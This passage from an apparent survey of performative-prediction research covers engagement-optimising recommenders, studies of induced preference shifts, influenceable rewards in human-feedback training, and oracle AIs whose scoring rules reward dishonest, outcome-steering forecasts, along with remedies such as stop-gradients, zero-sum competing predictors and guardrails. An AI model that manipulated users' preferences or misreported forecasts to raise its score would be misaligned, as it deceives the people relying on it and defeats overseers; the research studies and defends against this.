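In both formulas, the first term covers the items that system 2 wants and the second covers those that system 1 goes on consuming afterwards. If the benefit would be negative, system 2 does not visit the platform at all. The platform sees only T. Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5:

| Pull on system 1 (p) | Items consumed | Benefit to user |
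|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

As the content becomes more compulsive, engagement triples while the user's benefit falls to zero, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only p, the compulsiveness of its content, the content that maximises engagement gives the user exactly zero benefit. The platform can't detect this from session lengths, because better content also makes sessions longer.

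The researchers also prove that if the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it is either more compulsive or holds system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If no content is very compulsive and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users. A platform can learn which situation it is in by asking people how they feel after sessions of different lengths. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater than p.

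### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for this gap on a real platform, Twitter, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A journal published the study in 2025, and Milli had moved to Cornell Tech by then. Her co-authors included Dragan and Micah Carroll, who were working on alignment at Berkeley, so the team drew on both research communities.

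In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, to show what people would see if only their choice of accounts mattered. Participants read both sets in random order, without labels. They judged the emotions and politics of each tweet, reported how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

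The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. The table shows the main effects of the algorithm compared with the chronological list, in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers normally vary.

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed | +0.22 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
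| Reader's view of those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |

Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected, yet earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. Both results would be expected if engagement partly measures impulse. The team had predicted that the ranked tweets would make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep users coming back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger and more of the other two emotions measured.

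Milli, Carroll and colleagues built a third timeline from the tweets that each person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with what the person already believed, which could be a drawback of platforms using surveys instead of clicks.

The audit is good evidence about what the algorithm selected and how people felt just after reading it. But the participants came from a crowd-working site and answered on a single day in each wave of the study. The results cannot show whether months of angry tweets change what a person wants to read.

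### Preferences that move

The papers by Milli and colleagues and by Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people have fixed preferences, which a platform may misread. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, allow preferences to change. Dean, by then at Cornell, had earlier worked with Hardt on the delayed impact of lending rules.

In their model, a person's preferences are an arrow p of length 1, and each item is another such arrow q. The person's liking for the item is the inner product p·q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After the person sees the item, their preferences become

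p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1,

where η measures how impressionable they are. People therefore move towards things they like and away from things they dislike.

If η = 1 and a person's taste is about 0.98 documentary and 0.17 horror, each horror film they are shown doubles the horror part before rescaling. After five films the two numbers have roughly swapped, so the person likes horror films about as much as they once liked documentaries. The recommender's total shortfall from a perfect liking of 1 per film is only about 2.2, however many more horror films it shows.

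In general, if a recommender keeps showing a person any one item they like even slightly, its total shortfall, or *regret*, never exceeds a constant. It can therefore score almost perfectly while learning almost nothing about the person. When a platform does this to many people, roughly similar tastes converge on the nearest item in the catalogue. Dean and Morgenstern call this *mode collapse*.

They therefore propose a different objective, p_t·p_0, which rewards the recommender for keeping the person's preferences p_t close to their initial preferences p_0. Always showing the item closest to the person's original taste does badly by this measure, because small pulls in the same direction add up. A random mix of items can do much better if the designer chooses the probabilities so that the pulls balance around p_0. (Formally, p_0 must be the leading eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ.) Regret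 then grows only with the logarithm of time. This result requires a rich enough catalogue, users who become less impressionable over time, and knowledge of their initial preferences.

These results depend on the assumption that liking something makes a person like it more. Dean and Morgenstern note that boredom has the opposite effect, and they do not test the assumption on people. They relate the model to performative prediction, but credit the goal of leaving preferences alone partly to a 2021 paper by Carroll, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan.

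### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

The same four alignment researchers developed that work further in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which argues that a platform should predict how a new recommender would change people before deploying it. They were most worried about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Such a system can collect more reward later by changing someone's tastes now.

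1. Collect records of the lists that earlier recommenders offered and the items that users chose from them.
2. Train a neural network to predict each choice from the user's history. The network must first estimate the user's current preferences u, and an assumed formula then turns this estimate into a choice. The formula makes an item x more likely the larger x·u is.
3. Simulate the new recommender. It offers a list, the network predicts what the user picks, and both go into the history from which the network estimates the user's next preferences. Repeat this for as many rounds as needed.
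4. Compare the resulting preferences with "safe" ones. The paper uses two standards: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random. It calls the second standard "natural" preference shifts.
5. Train the recommender in this simulation on the sum

   r(u_t) + ν₁ r(u_0) + ν₂ r(u_random),

   where r is how much the user likes the chosen item under current, initial and "natural" preferences, and the weights ν set the strength of the penalty.

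In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight, so a recommender gains little by turning a documentary fan into a horror fan. Two thirds of its score still depends on what that person would have liked without the change.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the true preferences to check the estimates. These users tend to adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. Preferences are points on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. Users choose more predictably around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. The table gives average total scores for recommenders trained and evaluated with full knowledge of how users change. "Short-sighted" recommenders consider only the next choice.

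| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences towards a single point on the circle. Judged by users' initial preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company might consider it large. The short-sighted recommender also shifted preferences, although less, so limiting a system to the next choice does not by itself prevent it from changing preferences.

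A real platform would have to rely on the learned network from step 2. When the researchers trained the long-term recommender in that network's simulation, its true combined score was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The network ranked the two versions correctly, but it estimated the score without the penalty at 7.17, more than twice the true value. A platform could therefore use the network to judge which of two recommenders is safer, but the network's estimates might make a harmful one look acceptable.

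Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice. Their experiment is evidence that the method can reduce such influence where it exists, but it doesn't show how common that influence is.

### From feeds to chatbots

A feed can only choose from what other people have made, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for the person reading it. If the chatbot can change what people approve of through its replies, training it on human ratings (*reinforcement learning from human feedback*) may reward it for doing so. Bengio and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2026.

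Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, had already worked out a general version of the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Alignment methods usually assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which scores each of the system's actions. The paper replaces it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences. In this model, which the paper calls a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, the system's actions can change θ. The system's designer has to decide which state of mind to use when scoring each action.

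One option is to judge each action by the person's state at the time, θ_t, and maximise the total:

Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1),

where s is the state of the world and a the action. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly do this when they count clicks as they occur. This objective resembles performative risk, because the system helps to produce the standard that judges it.

In the paper's example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates them at first, so the first one scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later one scores +100. By the third round the total is positive, so the best policy over any longer period is to convert Bob and keep him converted. If the system counts rewards over a shorter period, this incentive can disappear, but other incentives to influence him can replace it.

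A second option is to judge everything by the person's initial state, θ_0. The system then has no incentive to convert Bob, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will act to keep him one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, approves of at the start of treatment. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

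The researchers compared eight objectives of this kind and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many situations the best action was to do nothing. They also argue that many common forms of training on human feedback most closely resemble the objectives that reward influence. These arguments concern the best policy under each objective, which a chatbot in training may not find. The researchers therefore identify an incentive, but don't show how strongly any particular chatbot responds to it.

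### Change compared with what?

To say that a system has shifted someone's preferences, one needs to know what those preferences would otherwise have been. Researchers don't agree on how to define that baseline, and each obvious candidate has problems.

Initial preferences are an easy baseline to define, but people change their minds for good reasons, and a system that keeps their preferences fixed is also influencing them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call this baseline very crude. In Dean and Morgenstern's work, preserving initial preferences is the recommender's whole objective, so it would treat a person's growing interest in something new as an error to correct.

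The random recommender allows preferences to change, but it is not neutral either. In the 2022 simulations, users who saw random lists drifted in the opposite direction from users of the engagement-driven recommenders. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, random items would pull people towards whatever direction dominates the catalogue, or towards its opposite. If most of the catalogue is angry political content, the "natural" preferences will reflect that. Carroll and his co-authors would rather have used the preferences of someone who could see all the available content and think it through, but there is no data on those preferences because no such person exists.

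Twitter's chronological timeline has the advantage that users could actually select it. But it favours accounts that post often, and people may have found some of those accounts through earlier recommendations.

Another option is to ask people whether they endorse the change, but their answer depends on when they are asked. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that it can satisfy her more easily by soothing her worries about her health, and she ends up happily eating fast food. She approves at the end but would have been horrified at the start. The researchers add that the same mathematics can describe both harmful and welcome influence, and that people's judgements change with the story told about it. No formula based only on the mathematical structure can therefore always classify influence correctly.

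Carroll and his co-authors offered two replies. In 2022 they argued that a baseline can be useful without being correct, because it marks out a range of changes that are probably harmless and lets people look more closely at anything outside it. This will also flag some good changes, so they combined two baselines. They also pointed out that ignoring the issue is not neutral, because ordinary engagement training does not penalize changing someone's preferences.

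In their 2024 reply, the researchers concede more, doubting that any definition of the best policy will settle the matter and citing the philosopher Derek Parfit's work on people whose values change over their lives. But people manage, without such a definition, to help friends whose wishes change, and the researchers hope that AI systems can reach similarly acceptable compromises.

The objection is most serious for the fifth step of the 2022 method, in which a computer optimises against a baseline that may be wrong. The first three steps do not need a baseline. A platform could simulate two recommenders, see that one leaves users with varied tastes while the other makes their tastes converge, and have people decide which to deploy.

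## Alignment researchers take up performative prediction, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 a small group of alignment researchers asked whether an oracle AI scored on accuracy would publish forecasts it knew to be wrong. They knew the older worry that such an oracle might choose a prediction that makes itself come true, and they questioned whether it would even do that. They judged a forecast by whether it matched the system's belief, so a system that announces 100% while expecting 80% has misreported, whatever one thinks of the event. This is easier to judge than whether a recommender has distorted someone's tastes, which depends on a baseline that researchers cannot agree on.

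Most earlier work had tried to remove the oracle's influence, for instance by having it predict a hypothetical world that its answer could not affect. Treutlein and Hudson, who were taking part in a training programme for alignment research, kept the influence and worked out what the scoring would reward. They published two posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, in December 2022 and January 2023. A few months later, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) turned the posts into a paper, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, which extended the results to events with more than two outcomes.

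### What a proper scoring rule rewards

A scoring rule S(p, y) pays a forecaster who announced probability p when the outcome turns out to be y. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects

S(p, q) = q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0).

The rule is *proper* if, for every belief q, announcing q maximises the forecaster's expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other announcement does equally well. Squared error, written as the score 1 − (y − p)², is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic rule, whose score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers train language models on this rule, under the name cross-entropy loss.

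Every proper rule has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where G is a convex function, meaning one that curves upward, and g is its slope. G(p) is the score that an honest forecaster expects on an event of probability p. For squared error it is 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 for a coin toss and 1 for a certainty. If the forecaster cannot affect the event, this does no harm, since the rule merely pays more for easy questions. If the forecaster can affect the event, the rule also pays it to make the question easier.

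To see how much, let f(p) be the probability that the forecaster assigns to the event after announcing p. This is the distribution map for a single event, and Oesterheld and colleagues treat its fixed points, where f(p) = p, as the standard of honesty. They assume that the forecaster has definite beliefs and knows f, while the person asking does not. As the announcement rises, the expected score changes at the rate

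g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p) f′(p).

The first term rewards moving the announcement towards the event's true probability. The second rewards shifting that probability in whichever direction raises the expected score. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best announcement only if the second term is also zero. This requires either that the announcement has no effect on the event there, or that the rule gives the same score whether or not the event happens. Under squared error, the two scores are equal only when the announcement is one half.

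Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn from a suitably smooth random family, the probability that the best forecast is a fixed point between the extremes is zero. Choosing a better scoring rule can't fully ensure honest forecasts, because for every strictly proper rule and every fixed point between the extremes, there is a world in which that fixed point is the only one and another forecast scores higher.

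Their proof starts with a case where whatever probability the forecaster announces becomes the true one. Every announcement is then a fixed point, and some score better than others. The proof then weakens the forecaster's influence very slightly, so that the event's probability falls a little short of the announcement and only one fixed point remains. If that fixed point was one of the lower-scoring ones, another announcement can still score higher, even though it is now slightly inaccurate.

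The crowdfunding site shows the same thing with numbers. There f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, and under squared error the rate of change is

2(0.3 − 0.5p) + 0.5(2p − 1) = 0.1

at every announcement. When the site announces the honest 0.6, accuracy gives it no reason to move, but its influence on backers still gives it a reason to go higher. Above 0.6 the penalty for inaccuracy grows, but the reward for influence grows exactly as fast, so the site goes all the way to 1. This is the performative optimum, but as a report of belief it is a lie, because the site expects one campaign in five to fail. A forecaster that understood backers less well might have stayed closer to the truth.

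### What they had derived, and what they borrowed

The first post contained most of this argument for events with two outcomes, but was written without knowledge of the literature on performative prediction. In the second, Treutlein and Hudson thank Alexander Pan "for bringing the performative prediction literature to our attention" and acknowledge that most results in both posts have analogues in that literature.

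The alignment work overlapped considerably with earlier research on performative prediction. The difference between the best forecast and the honest one corresponds to that field's distinction between a *performatively optimal* model and a *performatively stable* one. A bound on the distance between the two forecasts closely resembles one that Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020. The January post adopts both terms, along with the retraining procedures that lead to stable models. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point, because when the probability is held fixed, the best forecast is that probability.

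Some of the alignment researchers' work had no counterpart in performative prediction. A forecast p is a probability, so one can compare it directly with f(p), the probability of the event once p is announced. In the general performative prediction setting, a model's parameters have no true value to be compared with. Performative prediction researchers also usually take the loss as given and look for a good model, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) ask which loss a designer should pick if the forecaster is going to exploit it.

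This rules out a remedy that works in the older setting. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that adding a penalty term to the loss can bring stable and optimal models closer together. But a scoring rule with such a penalty is no longer proper, so it would reward false reports even about events the forecaster cannot influence.

The two literatures also rank the solutions differently. If announcing a forecast q makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.8q, retraining ends at 0.5, where the forecast matches the true probability. Someone who wants low loss will count this as a failure because 0.5 is the worst-scoring forecast, while someone who wants honesty will prefer it to an announcement of 1, which scores better but is off by ten percentage points. The two literatures are not completely divided on this, since Hardt and others had already described performative optima on recommender platforms as potentially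 manipulative. But Oesterheld and colleagues believed they were the first to connect stability with honesty.

### How dishonest, and whether a better rule helps

Setting the rate of change to zero gives the size of the misreport:

p − f(p) = f′(p) g(p)/g′(p).

So the error is at most L times the largest value of |g/g′|, where L is the steepest slope of f. (The same bound covers announcements of exactly 0 or 1.) For squared error, that value is one half. A forecaster whose announcement moves the event's probability by half a point for each point announced can therefore be wrong by up to 25 percentage points. The error is close to this limit when the honest forecast is just above 50%. If the honest forecast is 51%, the forecaster does best by announcing 100%, which makes the event's probability 75.5%. With half as much influence, the error can still reach 12.5 points.

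A designer can reduce the error by choosing a rule with a smaller ratio |g/g′|. One family of rules has g(p) = e^(Kp), which makes the ratio 1/K everywhere. The table shows what the crowdfunding site would announce under different rules.

| Scoring rule | Best announcement | True probability after it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
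| Exponential, K = 10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Exponential, K = 50 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The paper's positive result is for events with two outcomes. Given any known limit on the forecaster's influence, the designer can choose a proper scoring rule that keeps the error as small as they like.

But this makes the stakes extremely uneven. With K = 50, a given misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score about 72 billion times as much when the true probability is 75% as when it is 25%. A system trained on such a rule would have almost no incentive to get the lower probabilities right, and nobody could pay a human expert this way. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that guarantees a small error must have stakes that vary by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Even then, if there are several fixed points, the rule will favour the highest or the lowest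 of them.

The positive result fails with three outcomes. A two-outcome forecast can move only along a line, and the exponential rule penalizes errors heavily, relative to the reward for influence, everywhere along it. Three-outcome forecasts fill a triangle, and no rule can do the same in every direction. The paper proves that for any level of influence there is some error that no proper scoring rule can prevent, and that when influence is small, this error is at least proportional to it. Less influence therefore still means less dishonesty, but the designer can no longer get extra honesty by adjusting the rule. The negative result matters more because most questions worth asking an oracle have more than two possible answers.

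These are worst cases, so Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated random ones. For events with five outcomes, they made the true probabilities a random linear function of the forecast. They got an answer within the time limit for 948 of 1,000 such worlds. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities. The average error was 0.10, equivalent to shifting about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The error was below 0.042 in a quarter of the worlds and above 0.138 in another quarter. The forecasts were on average 0.15 from the fixed point.

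Stronger influence went with larger errors, but the correlation was only 0.31. The location of the fixed point mattered more. The theoretical bound, which is exact for two outcomes when influence is moderate, overestimated the five-outcome errors by 0.40 on average. These results describe forecasters that optimise perfectly in worlds drawn from a convenient distribution. They suggest that such a forecaster would commonly misreport by several points, but they give little evidence about how much influence a real forecaster would have.

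### Training that ignores the forecaster's influence

The dishonest incentive comes entirely from the term g(p) f′(p), so one can remove it by training the forecaster as if f(p) were a constant. Machine-learning software has an operation for this, the *stop-gradient*. A gradient tells the training algorithm which small change to a model would improve its score, and a stop-gradient makes the algorithm treat part of the calculation as fixed. What remains is

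g′(p)(f(p) − p),

which is zero only when the forecast is true, provided that g′ is positive. For the crowdfunding site it equals 0.6 − p. An announcement below 0.6 rises, one above it falls, and the site settles at the honest forecast.

Ordinary training often has this property without anyone planning it. Suppose the site announces a forecast, waits for one campaign to finish, and then moves the forecast slightly towards the outcome. The calculation takes the outcome as given and leaves out the announcement's effect on it. On average, these adjustments follow the formula above, and they cancel out at 0.6. Retraining in complete rounds also brings the forecast to 0.6.

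Training by trial and error would find the higher-scoring lie, because it compares announcements after backers have reacted to them. Treutlein and Hudson give policy gradients, a standard method in reinforcement learning, as an example. They add that someone can defeat a stop-gradient without noticing. For instance, a developer might train several versions under different settings, deploy each, and keep the one with the lowest error. This selection rewards steering even though no single training step did.

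They describe the difference as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses the forecast p, and the other chooses a belief q that matches f(p). If each takes the other's choice as given, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the forecasting part moves first and anticipates how q will respond, it chooses the performative optimum.

*No-regret learning*, the method that Farina and Perdomo used, also leads to honest forecasts if regret is measured on the campaigns that actually took place. A site that always announces 0.6 has no regret by this measure. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under some technical conditions such as a limit on how much scores can vary, a forecaster's average regret goes to zero exactly when its average error does. Some papers on performative prediction define regret differently, comparing the site's score with what it would have earned if it had announced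 something else and backers had responded. By this definition the site does have regret, because announcing 1 would have scored higher. An algorithm that achieves no regret in this second sense will learn to steer outcomes.

A third approach is to divide the influence among many forecasters. In a simple model of a prediction market, the market price is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts, and only the price affects the event. A trader's error is then at most their weight times the earlier bound. If the crowdfunding forecast were such a price, a trader with 1% of the weight would misreport by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Treutlein and Hudson note that Hardt and others had proved a similar result about firms with little power over a population. In both cases, honesty depends on no single participant having much influence, so a trader with much of the capital could still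 push the price away from the truth.

*Joint Scoring Rules*, a 2024 paper by Hudson, lists four ways an oracle could come to steer events through its predictions, even if ordinary training on past data ignores that influence. A model might internally search over possible predictions and compare their expected scores. Developers or markets might favour models that steer. A model trained only on history might generalise badly once its predictions start to affect events. Future systems might also come from a process that does not use gradients. The list does not show that any existing system misreports in order to steer, but training on history does not rule out any of the four.

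### An honest forecast that does harm

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the prediction. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This world has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. A forecaster could honestly report any of them, but a depositor would much prefer 10%.

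An oracle that maximised its score under squared error would announce that a run is certain. The true probability of a run would then be 94.6%, giving the oracle an expected score of 0.946. The best it could score by reassuring readers is about 0.92. The scoring rule need not favour runs for this to happen, because the oracle scores slightly higher when the outcome is more predictable, and here that outcome is a run.

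Stop-gradient training removes that preference but not the danger, because the outcome for the bank depends on an arbitrary starting value. A forecaster that starts below 60% will drift to 10%, and one that starts above 60% will drift to 90%. Treutlein and Hudson still think this is better than having the oracle choose, because an honest forecast gives people sound information to act on, and developers can try to use the system only where there is a single, safe fixed point. They concede that finding a fixed point may itself shape the world in harmful ways. They think the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence.

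That restriction would exclude many of the questions people most want answered, including what to do. The stakes also rise with the oracle's capability. *Joint Scoring Rules* cites an extreme case from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a longer study by Evan Hubinger, who had been a mentor on the forum posts, with Treutlein, Hudson and two others. The argument is that a powerful system rewarded for predictability might threaten human survival, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones. This applies the scoring rule's incentive to a system with almost unlimited influence. The mathematics supports the direction of the incentive, but the catastrophe would also require a system that could cause it and was actually optimising its score.

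### Predictors that compete

An oracle's answer often affects the world only through the decision of the person who asked. That person can then ask for a separate forecast for each option, such as what will happen if a company launches a product now and what will happen if it waits. Since each forecast already assumes a particular decision, announcing it should no longer change whether it is true.

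However, the predictor can now influence which action the person takes. Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that can be adapted to the company. Suppose launching now has a 50% chance of success and waiting has a 25% chance. The company will choose whichever plan looks more likely to succeed, and it pays an adviser by the logarithmic rule for a forecast about the chosen plan. An honest adviser expects a score of −0.69, because a 50% chance is the hardest to predict. If the adviser instead says that launching now has only a 20% chance, the company waits, and the adviser expects −0.56 for an accurate forecast about waiting. Othman and Sandholm proved that no *symmetric* scoring rule for a single adviser avoids this problem when the company always picks the plan that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify how good each one is.

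That condition matters for alignment. The company could pay the adviser according to how well things turn out for the company, but it would have to state fully what it values. Specifying human values completely is one of the hardest parts of the alignment problem, and an oracle was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Hudson's solution is to hire two or more advisers and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others, so that the payments add up to zero. Suppose there are two advisers, and the company believes the more favourable forecast for each plan.

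- If both are honest, both expect zero.
- If one claims that launching now has a 20% chance while the other says 50%, the company launches. The dishonest adviser expects to lose 0.22, and the honest one gains it.
- If both claim 20%, the company waits and both expect zero. But either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth about launching.
- If one exaggerates the chance of success after waiting to 60%, the company waits, and that adviser expects to lose 0.25 to an honest rival.

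An adviser no longer gains by steering the company towards a more predictable plan, because doing so makes the rival's forecast easier by the same amount. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company takes the plan it would choose if it knew the truth, and every adviser reports honestly about that plan. Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can give this guarantee, and concludes that developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

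The guarantee is weaker for plans the company does not choose. Nobody scores those forecasts, so an adviser loses nothing by a moderate lie, though a rival can exploit a large enough one. If the company needs reliable forecasts for other plans too, it can choose among them at random with a small probability. In earlier work with a single predictor, this required giving every plan some chance of being chosen, including disastrous ones. With competing predictors, the company can limit the random choice to plans it finds acceptable.

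The list of actions must also be detailed enough. Hudson describes a professor who asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about individual dishes, so the forecast can still affect what the professor orders and therefore its own accuracy. A finer list reduces this influence, and Hudson shows that a person can search a very long list with few comparisons by repeatedly dividing it in half. The method cannot reduce influence that bypasses the decision, as when depositors read the forecast in a newspaper.

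Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated person chose actions based on the networks' forecasts. To provoke steering, Hudson let training take into account how each forecast would affect the choice. Without a countermeasure, the networks became very accurate about the actions the person took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the person's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and results continued to rise.

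Another experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer. Hudson made one network produce two different forecasts by randomly switching off some of its units, and trained the forecasts against each other. This reduced steering faster and further than removing the reward for steering. Hudson suspects that the competing forecasts led the person to try a wider range of actions, which gave the network more to learn from.

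The main weakness is that the theorems assume all advisers know the same things. An adviser who alone knows something about one plan expects to beat its rivals on that plan, and so has a reason to get it chosen. Hudson acknowledges this gap, but replies that two predictors inside one model will share most of their information, and that the networks in the experiment did not become dishonest even though their forecasts differed. But those differences came from random noise in a single network, which is a mild test. Two systems trained separately on different data could disagree much more systematically.

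### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues instead build the safeguard into training. Their 2026 design, the Scientist AI, trains a predictor to approximate a *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from combining prior assumptions with a fixed body of data. They ban rewarding the predictor for the consequences of its answers, including the indirect case that worried Treutlein and Hudson, where a developer compares trained versions by their performance after deployment. Developers may later add the consequences of published predictions to the data, but only as ordinary observations for a new round of training.

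The predictor must still account for the effects of its answers, so Bengio and colleagues treat publishing an answer as an *intervention*, an action imposed on the world from outside. For the crowdfunding site, one could ask how likely success would be if the site published 0.4, and the predictor would output 0.5. Every such question has a definite answer, even if publishing that answer would change the probability.

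Choosing what to publish is a separate job. It falls to ordinary software around the predictor, which the paper calls the *scaffold*. The scaffold looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

Here Q is the predictor's probability for the event y given the background x, and *do* marks the intervention. The equation holds when the predictor would still assign the same probability after taking its publication into account. For the crowdfunding site, the solution is 0.6, the same fixed point as before. The scaffold solves for it explicitly, whereas the forecaster in stop-gradient training gradually moves to it.

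If there are several solutions, the scaffold picks one by explicit rules that people can audit. One acceptable rule is to prefer the solution with the lowest predicted probability of harm, which for the newspaper would mean publishing a 10% chance of a bank run. A further check, the *guardrail*, withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent. If a run has a 10% chance when the newspaper publishes nothing, announcing 90% would multiply the odds by 81, and any sensible threshold would block it.

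If no solution exists, the scaffold can publish a number that comes as close as possible to satisfying the equation, though this may not be very close. In the earlier example, where the event happens only if the forecast is below one half, the best choice is one half, which is still wrong by 50 percentage points. The randomised forecasts of Farina and Perdomo do better here. The scaffold can also give no forecast, which seems wiser in this case.

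One objection is that this only moves influence over the outcome from the predictor to the scaffold, since someone still decides whether the public hears 10% or 90%, and so influences whether the bank fails. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but reply that the choice is now made openly, under written criteria, instead of being a by-product of maximising a score. That is an improvement when everyone agrees which fixed point is worse, but it does not resolve the harder question of who sets the criteria when people disagree.

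An example in the paper shows that honesty alone would not prevent hidden steering. A marker moves one step left or right each round. If a predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true probability. The predictor could then guide the marker to position 10 using only accurate forecasts, by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

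To exclude this, Bengio and colleagues require training to be *consequence-invariant*. Roughly, if two possible futures are equivalent under the prior assumptions, swapping them must not change how training treats a predictor. In the example, one can swap left and right. A predictor with this symmetry cannot pull the marker towards 10 without pulling it equally towards −10 from the mirrored positions. The paper proves that the Bayesian posterior has the required symmetry. But a predictor that pulls the marker towards 0 is also symmetric, so the requirement does not exclude it. A partly trained predictor may also lack the symmetry, because its errors may favour one side.

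This leads to the objection that the paper treats at greatest length, which is that training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The reply is a bound. Group all possible predictors by how far they are from the honest posterior, and let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a group. Then at any point in training

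probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof takes a few lines, because the bound follows almost directly from the definitions. Its usefulness depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgements about each, or 10,000 errors in total. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 1 in 10^20,000. They argue that C should be modest because nothing in training favours the dangerous predictors.

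The paper acknowledges that nobody can yet calculate either number. The design is still a list of requirements, without a finished method for preparing the data. The chatbot example also depends heavily on the independence assumption. A network that has learned to underrate one kind of psychological harm would make the same mistake with every user, so a single flaw could produce most of the 10,000 errors.

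## The Tübingen groups since 2021: platform power and the evaluation of language models

Hardt moved from Berkeley to Tübingen, part-time in July 2021 and full-time in January 2022. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced in *Social perspective on computer science at the center of research* (2021) that he would lead a new department, Social Foundations of Computation, which would treat computer science as a social science from the ground up. Hardt said in the announcement that computer science "had neglected society."

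Mendler-Dünner, who had worked with him at Berkeley, was already leading a group there. In 2023 she became one of the first principal investigators at the new ELLIS Institute Tübingen, according to the institute's *From First PI to Full Professor*. She led its Algorithms and Society group. She left for a professorship at ETH Zurich in September 2026 but remains affiliated with the institute for another year.

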